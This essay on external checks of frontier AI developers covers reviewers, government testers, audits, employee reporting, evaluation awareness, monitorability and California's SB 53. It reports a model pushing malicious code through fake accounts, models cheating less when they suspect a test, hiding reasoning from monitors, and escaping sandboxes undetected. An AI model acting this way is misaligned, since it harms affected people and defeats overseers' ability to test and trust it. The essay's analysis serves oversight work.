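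Outsiders without special access also read the reports. Mowshowitz read all 186 pages of the August report and disputed one of its main arguments, that monitoring would probably reveal a badly misaligned model. Anthropic had found its models' break-ins only by searching 141,006 old test runs. Casar said the company had not fully answered questions about which models and what period those runs covered. Without that information, nobody outside the company can calculate a meaningful rate from the three known break-ins.

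### Government testers, auditors and staff

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release and uses its findings to help developers strengthen their safeguards. Unlike someone who only reads reports, it can run the models. But it depends on developers for early access, and AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for them.

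AISI has published findings that embarrassed both a developer and itself. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left the internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reported, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The institute and Anthropic investigated separately and published their accounts on the same day in October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised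 the test. Readers would have had only one of these explanations if Anthropic had published alone.

The institute does not always name the company. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) notes that in December the institute reported results for its most recently tested model under the code name DERWENT, without disclosing who had built it. Customers cannot act on such a result without knowing the developer, though researchers can still learn from it.

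AISI's American counterpart is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In 2024, when it was the US AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major models before and after release. It can also test public models without an invitation, and in 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That evaluation is weak evidence that it would be as blunt about an American company, which the US government wants to succeed.

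Audits are about to become more common. The six signatories of the White House Accord promised audits and other measures, but the accord set no dates for them. On December 3 the White House published some dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

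The companies can meet the December deadline without an audit taking place. They have to hire the auditor a month before their standards are due, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments covers publishing the results. If the auditor reports only to the company and its board, the public will learn little more than that an audit took place. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in the autumn that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, but the pledges are voluntary for now. Illinois will require independent audits by law from 2028.

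Anthropic already promises that about once a year a third party will review whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy. The review could establish that a risk report came out on time and went to the right people, but it would not cover whether the report's conclusions were correct.

Employees know the most, and they can notice what a company leaves out. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board hears about all such reports every quarter. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell the board but is not required to tell the public. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

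| Who checks | What they can see | How independent they are | What they may publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers the company chooses | Redacted text, some internal data and answers from staff | No financial interest under Anthropic's rules, but they need an invitation | Most findings; Anthropic had a veto in METR's 2026 review | They may miss what the company has not noticed |
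| UK AI Security Institute | Models before and after release, sometimes without safeguards | Publicly funded, but relies on developers for early access | Its own reports, sometimes without naming the developer | Limited time, and little view of internal use |
| US counterpart | Major models from companies that agreed, and public models | A government body, exposed to politics | Its own evaluations | Early access is voluntary |
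| Auditors under the accord | Not yet settled | The company hires them | No promise of a public report | No deadline for finishing |
| Employees | Potentially more than anyone else | They depend on the company for their jobs | Safety concerns, within confidentiality rules | They have to take a personal risk |

These checks work best together. A government tester could establish that a model is dangerous without knowing that staff use it with its safeguards off, while an employee who knows about that use could lack the evidence to persuade anyone. A reviewer with access to both the test results and the staff could connect these facts, but so far only the company can arrange that access.

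### When the model suspects a test

A developer can report its tests honestly and still mislead readers if the model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cheats on 2 percent of tasks when it suspects a test and on 20 percent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of evaluations, the developer will measure a cheating rate of

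0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% = 2.7%

In ordinary work, if the model has the same suspicion only 10 percent of the time, it will cheat 18 percent of the time, almost seven times as often. Even if the developer published every result and a careful reviewer confirmed them all, no one would learn this.

The 96 percent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway. Anthropic disclosed less about how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, which is what matters. Its system card reports that in 43 percent of one set of tests, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or of whether it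 made the model look safer or less safe.

One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57 and 53 percent). The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a developer could repeat the experiment on many tasks and publish both rates. Readers would learn more from them than from the share of tests in which the model was suspicious.

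Developers could try to avoid the problem by watching what models do in ordinary use, but AISI found that this is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the paper behind the December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had managed this with problems longer than about six minutes. In such cases, there is no written reasoning for a monitor to check.

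AISI also had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The tested version had its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. For readers to judge whether monitoring works, risk reports that rely on it will need to include results like these, along with how often the model refused.

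### Do legal duties displace voluntary disclosure?

Once a law sets out what a company must publish, the company's lawyers may advise it to publish nothing more. California's SB 53 gives them an extra reason, because it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a 186-page report contains many more statements than a short one. But a company that has already collected its test results for a regulator can publish more of them with little extra work. The ban also makes voluntary reports more believable, so a careful company has more to gain from publishing them.

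SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so one can compare what companies published before and after.

| Practice | Before January 2026 | From January 2026 to early December | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | A pilot on sabotage in 2025 | A second sabotage report, then general reports in February and August | The February rewrite of its policy |
| Reviews by METR | One, of the pilot | At least two, both in the spring | METR's own growth and interests |
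| OpenAI's reports of misaligned models | No published deadlines | Deadlines from September | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's results for its child-safety classifier | None | Published in November | Researchers' calls for such results |

In these examples, voluntary disclosure grew after the law took effect, but they are poor evidence that the law caused the growth. Anthropic had finished the main draft of its pilot report by August 20, 2025, a month before California enacted SB 53, so the practice was already developing. In 2026, models became more capable and several companies had embarrassing incidents, either of which could have led companies to publish more even without the law. The examples also come from only two companies and leave out any document that a company withheld because a lawyer objected.

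Anthropic's page about its voluntary commitments is just as ambiguous. In August 2025, its section on assessing risk opened with the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2025). By July 2026, Anthropic had added the Frontier Compliance Framework, its separate document for legal requirements, under the same heading (Anthropic, 2026). The company may be doing more than before, or it may have started counting legal duties as voluntary achievements. A reader would have to compare the commitments in both documents to find out.

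Displacement would be easier to recognise if a company dropped a detailed voluntary report soon after a law began to require a less detailed one. None of the cases in the table fits that pattern, but eleven months is a short time, and companies may still be working out how much the law requires. A comparison group of similar developers outside the law would also help, but SB 53 covered all the largest American developers at once, and the New York and Illinois laws will mostly apply to the same companies.
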